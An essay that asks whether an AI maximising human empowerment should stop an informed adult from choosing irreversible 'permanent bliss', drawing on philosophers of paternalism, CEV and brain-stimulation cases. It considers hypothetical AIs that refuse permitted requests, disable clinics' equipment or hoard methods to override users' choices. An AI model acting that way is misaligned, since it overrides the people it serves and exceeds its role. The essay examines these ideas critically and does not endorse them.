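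Feinberg rejects the defence that an option-preserving AI would offer, because he thinks interfering with an autonomous adult violates their sovereignty whether the purpose is their health, their wealth or "even his future open options". He counts those options as part of a person's well-being, so protecting them is also acting for the person's own good. If people could not give up future liberties for present benefits, they might have more liberty in total, but they would lose the power to decide how to spread it over their lives.

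Feinberg's closest example to permanent bliss is psychosurgery. A patient with uncontrollable rages or chronic suicidal depression considers an operation that may leave them calm but docile, and unable to start any project of their own. They may accept that risk, or even prefer lasting docility to their present condition. Feinberg holds that if their consent is fully voluntary, refusing them the operation would violate their autonomy. Unlike the healthy person in the standard case, this patient is trying to escape suffering. But Feinberg's principle does not require the patient to have a good reason, since he says that an autonomous person has the right to make even unreasonable decisions about their own life.

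Feinberg thinks a person can use a right to abolish that same right, and he argues by analogy with national sovereignty. Suppose Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, but the Soviet Union prevented it by threatening to invade. Canada could fairly complain that the threat had violated its sovereignty, even though the threat also preserved its independence. The comparison is imperfect, because Canadians would still have votes and lives of their own after the union, while a person in permanent bliss would have nothing comparable. But it does show that a sovereign power can decide to end itself without contradiction, so Mill's phrase about being free not to be free cannot settle the matter by logic alone.

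Sovereignty in this sense is all or nothing. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters is a less serious infringement than a squadron of fighter jets over the capital, but both infringe the country's sovereignty. Feinberg therefore does not allow a person's good to outweigh their right, however much good is at stake.

Arneson later rejected this. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* he calls the refusal to weigh the right against anything else "fanaticism". Interference can reduce a person's control over their life a great deal or hardly at all, and it can benefit them enormously. He imagines a young adult who wants to die because of a passing disappointment, such as failing to get a job or seeing someone else adopt a rabbit he had hoped to take home. The young man is competent, knows the facts and knows that he would get over it. On Feinberg's principles he has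 a right to kill himself, and nobody may forcibly stop him. Arneson thinks a theory that gives this result has gone badly wrong.

Arneson proposes that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others. In his view, coercion may be justified in extreme cases when someone fails in that duty. The duty weakens as a person's remaining opportunities shrink, so someone dying in great pain may end their life. Arneson denies that the capacity for rational choice has unlimited value, and says that people can reasonably give up some of it in exchange for other goods.

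That last point makes his view a poor defence of an option-preserving AI. Arneson would stop a person from wasting their life, so he has to ask how good the life they are choosing would be. If intense pleasure is a great good, a life of permanent bliss might be very worthwhile, at least for the person living it. If it is a minor good, a healthy young person who chose bliss would be throwing away a precious opportunity. Counting options cannot settle which of these is true. The interference is also more serious than requiring a seat belt, because it overrules the largest decision the person will ever make.

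Arneson also objects that Feinberg's rule benefits people who already choose well and rarely need protection from themselves. People who choose badly through no fault of their own tend to have worse lives and could gain most from sensible interference. An AI that summed empowerment would instead be strictest with the people who had the most options.

### Slavery without a master

Many of the best reasons for banning slave contracts don't apply to permanent bliss, because they have to do with the owner. To enforce such a contract, the state would have to hunt down a slave who ran away, bring them back in irons and prosecute anyone who had helped. Feinberg thinks a state can refuse to do this without being paternalistic. A society may also object to one person exploiting another's weakness or recklessness, even when the other agrees. But nobody owns a person in permanent bliss or has to force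 them to stay. A company might profit from the procedure, but it would gain no power to command them.

Ten offers a further reason, which depends on the slave changing their mind. After a few years, a slave may be ill from overwork, hate their condition and refuse to obey. If the owner then goes to court, enforcing the contract would mean helping one person harm another who no longer consents. Refusing to enforce it therefore protects an unwilling person from someone else, which Mill's principle allows. Ten would enforce a milder contract that both sides had to renew often, and would not stop anyone who wished to remain a slave for life.

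A person in permanent bliss feels intense pleasure, does not want to get out, and does not form new plans that their condition could frustrate.

Regan tried to extend the idea of harm to a later self much further. He suggested that a terrible accident may make a motorcyclist more prudent, and so, in the relevant respect, a different person from the one who rode without a helmet. Making the earlier person wear a helmet would then protect somebody else. Feinberg finds this contrived, because the injured rider keeps the same name, the same marriage and the same debts. Ten raises a more damaging problem. If the accident kills the rider or leaves them unable to form new values, no later self exists to be harmed. The argument would then justify interference to prevent moderate injuries but not death or the most severe brain damage. It could even count against helmets, because they save lives and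 so increase the number of later selves who regret an accident.

The same problem arises with permanent bliss. If a faulty procedure left people miserable, or wanting to return but unable to say so, an AI could stop it to protect their later selves. If the procedure worked perfectly, that reason would disappear. But it would be odd if perfecting a procedure that ends all further choice removed the objection to it, so the case for prevention probably cannot rest on protecting later selves.

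Permanent bliss most resembles slavery in being final. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of any engagement except contracts about money, and permanent bliss leaves them none. But refusing to recognise a slave contract is a mild response, because the would-be slave can still move in with the master and obey every order for as long as both are willing. An AI that disabled the equipment for permanent bliss would leave the person no way to live as they had chosen. The slavery example therefore supports withholding help with an irreversible choice more clearly than it supports using force to prevent one.

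Prevention may also restrict other people. If the AI stops a surgeon from performing the procedure, the surgeon loses some liberty for someone else's good. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism and suggests it may need a stronger justification, since the AI cannot tell the surgeon that the restriction is in their own interest.

### Having to go on choosing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that making people choose can itself be paternalistic. People often prefer to leave a decision to someone else because they are busy, know little about the subject or do not want the responsibility. Suppose an employee asks for the standard pension plan, but the employer insists that they study the alternatives because choosing will be good for them. The employer has overruled a decision the employee had already made.

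Some people might want permanent bliss partly because they find decisions exhausting. They may think that a life without decisions would be better even if it were only mildly pleasant. Feinberg allows for this when he says that freedom is one good among many, and that people have sometimes got along well with very little of it. An AI that keeps such a person in ordinary life makes them go on deciding what to do every day, because it has judged that being able to decide is worth more than what they would have had instead. It is therefore taking a view about how they should live, even though it doesn't force them to do anything in particular.

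Sunstein's argument does not fully extend to permanent bliss. Someone who leaves a decision to an expert can usually take it back, and the expert goes on making decisions for them as circumstances change. In permanent bliss, only those who keep the person's body alive make decisions for them. The argument applies more easily to a person who wants a month of artificial pleasure and asks an AI to run their affairs until they return. An AI that refused because this would reduce the person's choices for a month would be acting like the employer.

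### When refusing closes the option

An AI could try to avoid the charge of paternalism by only refusing to help. Feinberg's account of slave contracts seems to support this. He argues that a state that declines to enforce them forbids nothing and only withholds a service, and that nobody can disobey a rule that merely fails to give them a legal power. He makes the same point about same-sex couples, who at the time could not marry but could still live together. That example now counts against him, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that states must let same-sex couples marry. The couples could not get a legal marriage from anyone else, so the states shut them out of it by withholding it.

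Mill's remarks support both answers. He says that whether a government should help people, as opposed to restraining them, is not strictly a question of liberty. But he also says that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it, because every increase in price is "a prohibition" for people who cannot pay. By the same reasoning, an AI that refuses to perform the procedure prohibits it for anyone who cannot afford or reach another provider, and for everyone if there is no other provider.

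A very capable AI might well be the only provider of permanent bliss. If it ran the hospitals and laboratories, it could keep everyone out of that state without restraining anybody. Mill feared something similar from governments. He wrote that if the roads, railways, banks, insurance companies, universities and charities all became branches of the state, a free press and an elected legislature would not be enough to make the country free except in name. Where everything goes through a bureaucracy, he argued, nothing that the bureaucracy really opposes can happen.

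How the AI came to be in this position matters. If it bought up the other clinics or persuaded a government to close them, its refusal is the last step in preventing the procedure. If the AI alone has the skill to operate, the person has lost nothing they would have had without it, and the refusal looks more like a surgeon declining an unusual request. The AI could make its refusal less final by publishing the method so that others could learn it. But an AI that maximised empowerment would have a strong reason not to publish, because more people would choose bliss if it did.

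The AI's reason for refusing also matters. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), the philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin argues that a court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract because it does not want to help one person exploit another, and not, as critics say, to protect people from their own bad bargains. On her account, conduct is paternalistic when someone substitutes their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. Omissions as well as actions can be paternalistic in this sense.

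Two surgeons might both decline to perform the procedure for permanent bliss. The first does not want to spend her career ending people's active lives, but accepts that the decision belongs to the patient. The second thinks the patient is making a mistake and hopes that refusing will keep them in ordinary life. On Shiffrin's account, only the second is paternalistic, although both refuse.

An option-preserving AI resembles the second surgeon. Its objective gives it no reason to refuse except to keep the person's options open. The company that built the AI could have a reason more like the first surgeon's, if it did not want its product to perform irreversible procedures on healthy people. That would make the refusal less paternalistic, but it would be a weaker excuse if the company controlled the only means of permanent bliss, because the people it refused could not go elsewhere, as a single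 surgeon's patients can.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their autonomy against their wellbeing and generally favour autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, treat ordinary decisions similarly. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. But the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm.

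Neither company wrote these rules with permanent bliss in mind, and they could lead to different answers. Anthropic's rule would favour helping if the procedure were legal, though the word "generally" leaves room for an exception when a choice is this extreme. Under OpenAI's rules, the answer would depend largely on whether permanent bliss counts as self-harm. The person would say it doesn't, because they expect to feel better than they ever have, but someone who measures harm by lost options would count it among the worst cases.

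Both documents are mainly about what a model should do when someone asks it for something. Anthropic's separates harm the model causes from harm it has not been asked to prevent, and says the model's role should limit how far it intervenes to prevent the second kind. A model that followed this might decline to perform the procedure, but it would have little justification for disabling a clinic's equipment. An AI whose objective was to preserve people's options would have a reason to do both.

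## Would the person's better-informed self agree to be stopped?

Stopping someone seems less paternalistic if they would have agreed to it with more knowledge and more time to think. If a friend is about to drink from a mislabelled bottle, taking it away gives them what they want. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell used this kind of argument to defend an AI that would prevent suicide, which, like permanent bliss, reduces a person's empowerment to zero.

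### Leaving after five hundred years

A commenter called JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years with an AI devoted to increasing her empowerment. In her scenario, she climbs mountains, proves theorems and skis on the moons of Saturn, then decides that this universe is not for her and that she wants to die, probably with a ceremony and some art. She asked how the AI would react.

Cannell conceded that an AI serving only that person's empowerment "would not want you to ever give up", but added that by then the person might be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. Cannell also said that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides, because each would hardly lower humanity's total empowerment.

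JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, the design had failed. The AI would also resist much smaller losses, since it would aim to keep her empowerment as high as possible. Having the AI serve all of humanity doesn't fully solve the problem, since it would still have a reason to prevent even a tiny loss of total empowerment. If it did let the person go, it would do so because they made little difference to the total, without giving their decision any weight.

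Another commenter, Stephen Zhao, had considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it partly because of this problem. Zhao argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept the consequences, even if they lose options. Tourists do this when they take a submarine deep into the ocean, and so do protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Zhao also cited the copilot that kept a lunar lander hovering when the player wanted to land. The worst case would be someone who wants to die, cannot, and keeps feeling worse. Zhao concluded that human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization", probably even with a careful definition.

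Cannell answered that people who seem to give up empowerment are mostly exchanging one kind for another. The submarine trip costs money, but the tourist gains knowledge and a good story to tell. Cannell accepted that a few choices, such as eating an expensive meal alone at home, do trade empowerment for pleasure, and proposed that an AI could learn these short-term wants separately. Permanent bliss also trades empowerment for pleasure, but it lasts for the rest of the person's life, so it is not a short-term want.

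Cannell made a more damaging concession elsewhere in the thread. The case for empowerment assumes that, over a long enough period, pursuing almost any goal takes much the same steps as pursuing the power to achieve it. Cannell admitted that this "clearly doesn't converge for suicidal agents", but argued that empowerment still gives the right answer because an ideal AI, one that followed people's coherent extrapolated volition, would also prevent suicide. To defend that argument, Cannell needed to show that suicidal people would not want to die if they thought about it properly.

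### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should aim to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision without giving him what he wants, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. The AI would estimate everyone's volition, allow for how people influence one another as they mature, and act where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough.

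Such an estimate can be close to a person's actual decision or far from it. Yudkowsky calls it short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, as Fred would if told where the diamond was. The person would accept a medium-distance estimate only after long education and argument, and their present self could not understand a long-distance one.

In the standard case, a short-distance estimate matches the person's request, because they already know what the procedure does. They would be in Fred's position if they expected intense pleasure from a procedure that actually left people numb. The AI would need a longer-distance estimate to turn an informed request into a refusal, and Yudkowsky warns people against using such estimates on one another. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

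Yudkowsky holds a powerful AI to a different standard. He thinks it would not help Fred to have a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous but granted it when he insisted. This supports having an AI decline to perform the procedure for permanent bliss. It gives less support to having the AI disable the equipment, because the genie in his example would itself create the danger.

Yudkowsky also discouraged people from guessing what his method would conclude. On one mailing list, he asked them to donate at least $10 to his institute before arguing about it. Cannell nevertheless offered four arguments that an AI following the method would prevent suicide.

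### Bob and the cosmic ray

In Cannell's first argument, Bob is happy and well adjusted until a cosmic ray hits his brain and causes a benign tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this. Cannell says that Bob's earlier wish to live outweighs his later wish to die, no matter when the ray struck. The later Bob would probably also accept a cure. Cannell argues that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would choose to end their suffering without dying if they believed they could.

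The point about the cure is persuasive where it applies, because the cure gives Bob what he wanted from death while letting him live. But a person who asks for permanent bliss may not be suffering, so there may be nothing to cure. The closest equivalent would be to offer them the same pleasure without the loss of choice. Cannell expects that posthumans, people whom technology has freed from biological limits, could have almost any pleasure at any time for free. Someone who wanted only the pleasure would have no reason to turn that down, so the AI could fairly say that their better-informed self would rather keep the ability to choose. But such an offer may be impossible if the most intense pleasure leaves no attention for anything else, and it would not satisfy someone who also wanted to stop making decisions.

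The appeal to Bob's earlier self is weaker. We side with the earlier Bob because a tumour changed his mind without giving him any reason to change it. If he had instead come to want bliss after twenty years of reading and reflection, his younger self would have no more authority than the younger self of someone who has lost their religious faith. The appeal would also require an AI to force permanent bliss on Bob if he had wanted it all his adult life and the tumour had made him dread it.

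### Other possible Bobs

Cannell then imagines all the possible versions of Bob. The suicidal ones prefer worlds without them, and the others prefer worlds in which they live. An AI can satisfy both groups by making happy Bobs more common and suicidal Bobs rarer, for example by stopping the cosmic ray or preventing suicidal thoughts from arising. Cannell describes this as making suicidal Bob cease to exist without killing him.

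This agreement doesn't hold for bliss. The versions of Bob who want bliss want to exist in it, not to be rarer, while the other versions want to exist and go on choosing. Making either group rarer would therefore satisfy one group against the wishes of the other.

The argument also works better before the wish exists. Once a person wants bliss, an AI can no longer prevent the wish and could only change the person's mind. If replacing someone's wish counted as satisfying them, the AI could satisfy the reluctant versions of Bob just as well by making them want bliss.

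### Patience

Cannell's third argument is that people discount the future because they cannot predict or control it well. With more knowledge and better foresight, they would give later years more weight and so care more about keeping their power to shape those years. Suicide ends that power, so Cannell concludes that a sufficiently patient version of anyone would reject it.

But patience can make permanent bliss more attractive, because bliss lasts. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 1 unit of pleasure, a day in bliss is worth 10, and the procedure requires a year of preparation with no pleasure at all. The person could live indefinitely either way and cares only about pleasure. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, they would value ordinary life at 100 units and bliss at about 26, so they would decline the procedure. If they were more patient, with a factor of 0.999, they would choose bliss,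 which would be worth about 6,900 units to them, compared with 1,000 for ordinary life.

Such a person might still seek a lot of power first, to pay for the procedure, protect their body and improve the equipment. Cannell's AI would help with all of this, but the conflict would come when they wanted to use the power for bliss. Zhao made a similar point about money, warning that an AI with too long a time horizon would always have people hoard more and never let them spend it.

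### Other people's wishes

Cannell also argues that most people are not suicidal and prefer that others not be, so if an AI simulated many people's futures and looked for agreement among their future selves, even weak preferences against other people's suicides would eventually prevail. Zhao noted elsewhere in the thread that several countries have legalised euthanasia, which suggests that this preference has limits.

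Yudkowsky's method considers how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. People who want bliss for themselves probably care more about it than strangers care about stopping them, but they might be far fewer than 10%. Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, which would favour those who object to bliss. Before he finished the essay, he decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's initial design.

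People's present agreement might not last either. *CEV*, an online post about Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that agreement becomes harder the further an AI extrapolates, because people's distant ideals vary more than their immediate wants. Nearly everyone today might object to a neighbour entering permanent bliss, but after centuries of reflection some might admire it.

Even lasting agreement could consist entirely of other people's wishes, so it would not show that the person who wants bliss agreed to be stopped. Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uncomfortable that it could coerce individuals in this way, and Yudkowsky accepted that it could. He refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the design because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong, though he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would soon add such a list. If that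 list included a right to control one's own life, the majority could lose its power to forbid bliss.

### Is choosing good in itself?

The arguments about possible selves, patience and other people all assume that people who thought long enough would mostly want to go on choosing. A hedonist about wellbeing has reason to doubt this. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the philosopher Roger Crisp defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and that only its pleasantness makes it good. On this view, choice is useful because it usually helps people find pleasure. Someone guaranteed intense pleasure no longer needs choice for that purpose. If their better-informed self was a hedonist who cared mainly about their own wellbeing, that self would not agree to be stopped.

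*In Defense of Happiness* acknowledges that few philosophers today are hedonists. But Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that hedonism deserves another look. Bramble bases the defence on the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects their experience. For example, if a novelist's friends secretly dislike her books but this never affects her experience, their opinion does not harm her.

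The same principle suggests that losing one's options is not in itself a harm. A person in permanent bliss loses the pleasures that work and friends would have brought, but gets far more pleasure in return. Anyone who thinks this person is still worse off has to explain how a loss the person never feels could be bad for them.

Bramble identifies three objections that have turned philosophers against hedonism. The best known is based on Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions that many people say they would refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks long treated this objection as decisive, but experiments since about 2010 have cast doubt on it. People may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. The objection also concerns illusions, which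 permanent bliss does not involve.

Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) describes another objection, that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine" because it reduces all value to a single common denominator. The objection applies more directly to bliss, which replaces everything in a life with one kind of feeling. A hedonist can accept that result, or can hold that a pleasure adds less to a life each time it is repeated, and so might turn bliss down.

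The remaining objection relies on the resonance constraint, the idea that something can be good for a person only if it would appeal to them. The constraint is a reason not to impose bliss on people who find it repellent, but it is no objection in the standard case, where bliss appeals to the person more than anything else.

### Yudkowsky's case against happiness alone

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky explains why he rejects a life of pure pleasure. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them.

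Yudkowsky argues that an action can make us happy without happiness being our only reason for it. If he takes a painkiller for a headache while writing, he feels relief, but that may not be his most important reason for taking it. To show that happiness is all we value, someone would have to show that nothing else matters to us in any decision. He does not think that things have value when nobody experiences them, and says he would not value art that no one ever saw. But he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He also cares whether people reached their situation through their own efforts, and says that becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" does not appeal to him.

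The essay argues well against the claim that everyone ultimately wants only pleasure, and it shows that a person can fully understand the offer of bliss and still refuse it. But it largely describes what Yudkowsky values, so it cannot show that someone who has thought just as hard and wants only pleasure is mistaken.

Yudkowsky and the hedonist are also partly answering different questions. Hedonism about wellbeing is a theory of what is good for a person, while Yudkowsky asks what is worth caring about. A scientist could believe that permanent bliss would be best for her and still refuse it because she wants to finish her research. So most people's better-informed selves might decline bliss even if hedonism is true, just as some might accept it if hedonism is false.

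Yudkowsky's concern for freedom does not clearly favour prevention either. *Free to Optimize*, another essay on what people might want from a superintelligence, defends the wish to "really steer my own life" rather than merely believe that one does. Someone who enters permanent bliss stops steering their life, but an AI that prevents them from entering it also takes away their control over the largest decision of their life.

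### Looking back on the choice

The appeal to a better-informed self works well against mistakes. If a person has misunderstood the procedure, or a tumour has produced the wish, an AI can reasonably say that their better-informed self would want it to step in. The appeal is much less helpful when an informed person has a settled wish, because the result then depends on which values the AI expects them to develop.

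Later regret cannot settle whether the person's better-informed self would agree to be stopped. One sign that Fred really wanted box B is that he would regret choosing box A and be satisfied with box B. But a person in permanent bliss never regrets anything, and someone the AI stopped might resent it for years or might come to be glad of it. If they would come to be glad, they would end up satisfied either way, and the test could not show which outcome they really wanted.

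When an AI cannot predict what humanity would decide, Yudkowsky wants it to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Opponents of permanent bliss could cite this as a reason to stop the person, since bliss closes every option. The person could answer that they have now made their decision. Yudkowsky was writing about the future of humanity, and his rule does not settle which side is right about a single person's life.

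He also does not treat the result as binding. He writes that a coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. If the AI predicted that people would condemn permanent bliss after long reflection, the person could still think that judgment was wrong.

Appealing to a person's better-informed self also weakens Cannell's original case for empowerment, which was that an AI could help people without a detailed model of their values. An AI would need such a model to find out whether a particular person's better-informed self would refuse bliss. An AI that only maximised empowerment would act the same way whatever the answer was.

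## Can anyone choose permanent bliss knowingly and freely?

The standard case assumes that the person who asks for permanent bliss is informed and asks freely. An AI that received a real request would have to find out whether this was true. If nobody could choose permanent bliss knowingly and freely, even soft paternalists could support forbidding it to everyone.

### Who would enter an experience machine?

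The procedure doesn't exist, so the best evidence about who would want it comes from surveys about Nozick's experience machine, which offers simulated lives. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) asked 79 students whether they would accept Nozick's original offer, which let users out every two years. Only 16% said they would plug in.

Some who refused had not accepted the terms of the offer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of them resisted part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The standard case also excludes effects on others, so refusals of this kind provide little evidence about it.

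In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people simply prefer the life they already have. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. 87% preferred to stay when the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. The encyclopedia reports only the first result, as 13% choosing reality, and omits the prison, which makes people's attachment to the machine look stronger than it was. Even so, half of the students turned down a very pleasant real life, while far fewer than half of people will enter the machine from ordinary life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

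Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's version has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid both biases by asking 82 people about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of them thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

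Rowland then gave 81 people a version in which both of Boris's possible lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose the real one. The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is a serious flaw according to the encyclopedia. Rowland replies that people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. The two results are consistent if most people value living in reality but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

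### From a simulated life to pure pleasure

Wanting a simulated life is weak evidence of wanting permanent bliss. People in the experience machine feel as if they are writing novels and falling in love, and in Weijers's story they also feel that they are making their own decisions. Someone might want the machine for those experiences and have no interest in a state without any activity. Nozick's first objection to plugging in is that "we want to do certain things", and he calls it "a kind of suicide". Both remarks apply at least as well to permanent bliss, so surveys about the machine may overstate how many people would want such bliss.

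In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, however, 29% of people said they would enter an experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill that greatly improved how they felt and left their perception of the world unchanged. Many people therefore seem to object to the illusion, or to the tank and electrodes, more than to artificial pleasure. Permanent bliss involves no illusion either, but people who take the pill can still go to work and see their friends, so the study does not show that anyone would give these up.

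The closest evidence is a study K. Inglis conducted at a Chinese university in 2021. Inglis described a machine that gives its users a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that a world in which every sentient being was connected to such a machine would be a good future to aim for. But the question was about connecting everyone, and a person could want bliss for herself yet think it would be terrible if nobody remained outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that participants may have imagined the state as boring or disgusting, whatever the description said.

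Nobody in these surveys faced a real choice, but the results suggest that a wish for permanent bliss would be unusual. An unusual wish can still be free. However, if few people want bliss after careful thought, confused or desperate people could make up a large share of those who ask for it.

### The woman who could not stop

Some evidence comes from people who have experienced artificial pleasure through brain stimulation. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, reports that she found the stimulation erotic, especially when she turned it up almost to full power.

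Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the original report on what happened next. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. Over two years, she suffered frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

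Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting a drug from liking it. According to the incentive-sensitization theory, wanting grows as an addiction develops, while liking does not. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review by the theory's originators, stresses that liking need not decline either, so an addict may enjoy the drug as much as ever but want it far out of proportion to that enjoyment.

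Evidence from humans supports the distinction between wanting and liking. When researchers gave ordinary people L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine in the brain, their ratings of pleasure did not rise. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* also reports that the dopamine surges from amphetamine match how much more of the drug people want, but correlate poorly with how much they like it. An AI that relied on dopamine to check whether a procedure for permanent bliss works could therefore approve one that produced endless craving and little pleasure, and the people who underwent it could not tell anyone.

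The woman's behaviour also makes it hard to say what she was asking for. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes two common tests of whether a desire is autonomous. The first is whether people want the desire to move them to act, and the second is whether they hold it because they believe its object is valuable. When the woman begged others to keep the device from her, her desire for it seems to have failed the first test and probably the second, so someone who took the device away might have been carrying out her own wishes. This reasoning does not apply to a person who asks for permanent bliss, defends the wish with reasons and never asks anyone to protect them from it.

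She was also far from permanent bliss, since she could still act and was often anxious. Her case illustrates the danger of devices that people can keep using, but it tells us much less about a state in which a person has nothing left to seek.

### The man who wanted to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man made a much calmer request. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described him in a 2012 paper called *How Happy Is Too Happy?*

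According to Nautilus, the man had come in for a new battery, and Synofzik tested settings from 1 to 5 volts while the man rated his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt, he rated his happiness about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him close to normal on both scales.

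The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He felt fine, but he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood. In their paper, he and his colleagues wrote that raising someone's happiness this way was not necessarily unethical. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the person and that the treatment was expensive. The man eventually stopped coming to his appointments.

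His request has several marks of a voluntary choice. He had already tried the higher setting, and he asked for it a day later, at a voltage that gave him a roughly normal mood. He had also found 5 volts too strong, so he was not demanding as much stimulation as possible. He could not know from a short series of tests what weeks at 4 volts would be like, but a doctor could have turned the device down again if he disliked it. The case shows that a person can want artificial happiness without wanting it compulsively, but not that this man would have given up his ability to act in exchange.

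Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses another patient, a young woman who suddenly felt very well under stimulation although her compulsions had not improved. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone, but he switched the device off, telling her that his job was to treat her complaints. Schermer thinks he was probably justified, but not on the grounds that she was too happy to decide, since a better mood alone does not make someone incompetent. Stimulation can impair judgement, though, so doctors should check whether patients still understand and weigh the facts.

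Schermer leans towards the view that it is enough for a patient to approve of a change in their own outlook afterwards, provided that they know what caused it. Other philosophers require approval beforehand. In practice, she would find it reassuring to have both kinds of approval, one with the current on and one with it off.

Approval afterwards cannot show that a person chose permanent bliss knowingly and freely, because they would either be unable to reflect on the change or would do so in a state that might make almost anything seem good. The person can approve beforehand, and in the standard case they do so with a brain that nobody has altered. If approval afterwards were essential, no request for permanent bliss could count as a knowing and free choice, but neither could a patient's refusal of treatment that would have saved their life, since the patient would not be alive to approve.

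### A state that nobody can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014). We can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some also change what we care about. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but becoming a vampire may itself make people love being one. Her main realistic example is having a first child. In such cases, people cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining how each future would feel and picking the one they prefer.

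Permanent bliss is transformative in both respects, and someone considering it has even less information than Paul's future vampire, because those who have entered it cannot describe it. The person considering it can understand every fact about the procedure and still not know what a year of bliss is like.

How much this ignorance matters depends on why a person wants bliss. A hedonist who wants it because it is intensely pleasant needs good evidence that it will be, but doesn't need to know exactly how it will feel. Similarly, a patient can sensibly accept a painkiller without being able to imagine the relief. Someone who pictures bliss as an endless summer afternoon is in a weaker position, because they may be choosing something the procedure doesn't provide.

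Paul suggests that people can make transformative choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out badly. She does not argue that anyone should stop them. Her test fits permanent bliss poorly, since a person in that state might be unable to take in what they had discovered. But if not knowing what an experience is like made a choice too uninformed to respect, a government could forbid people to have a first child.

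A short trial would remove some of the ignorance. A person who spent a week in the same intense pleasure and then returned to ordinary life would know far more about it than any description could tell them. But the trial might also damage their judgement. If it had the effect that incentive-sensitization theory describes, they would come back craving bliss more than their enjoyment of it warranted.

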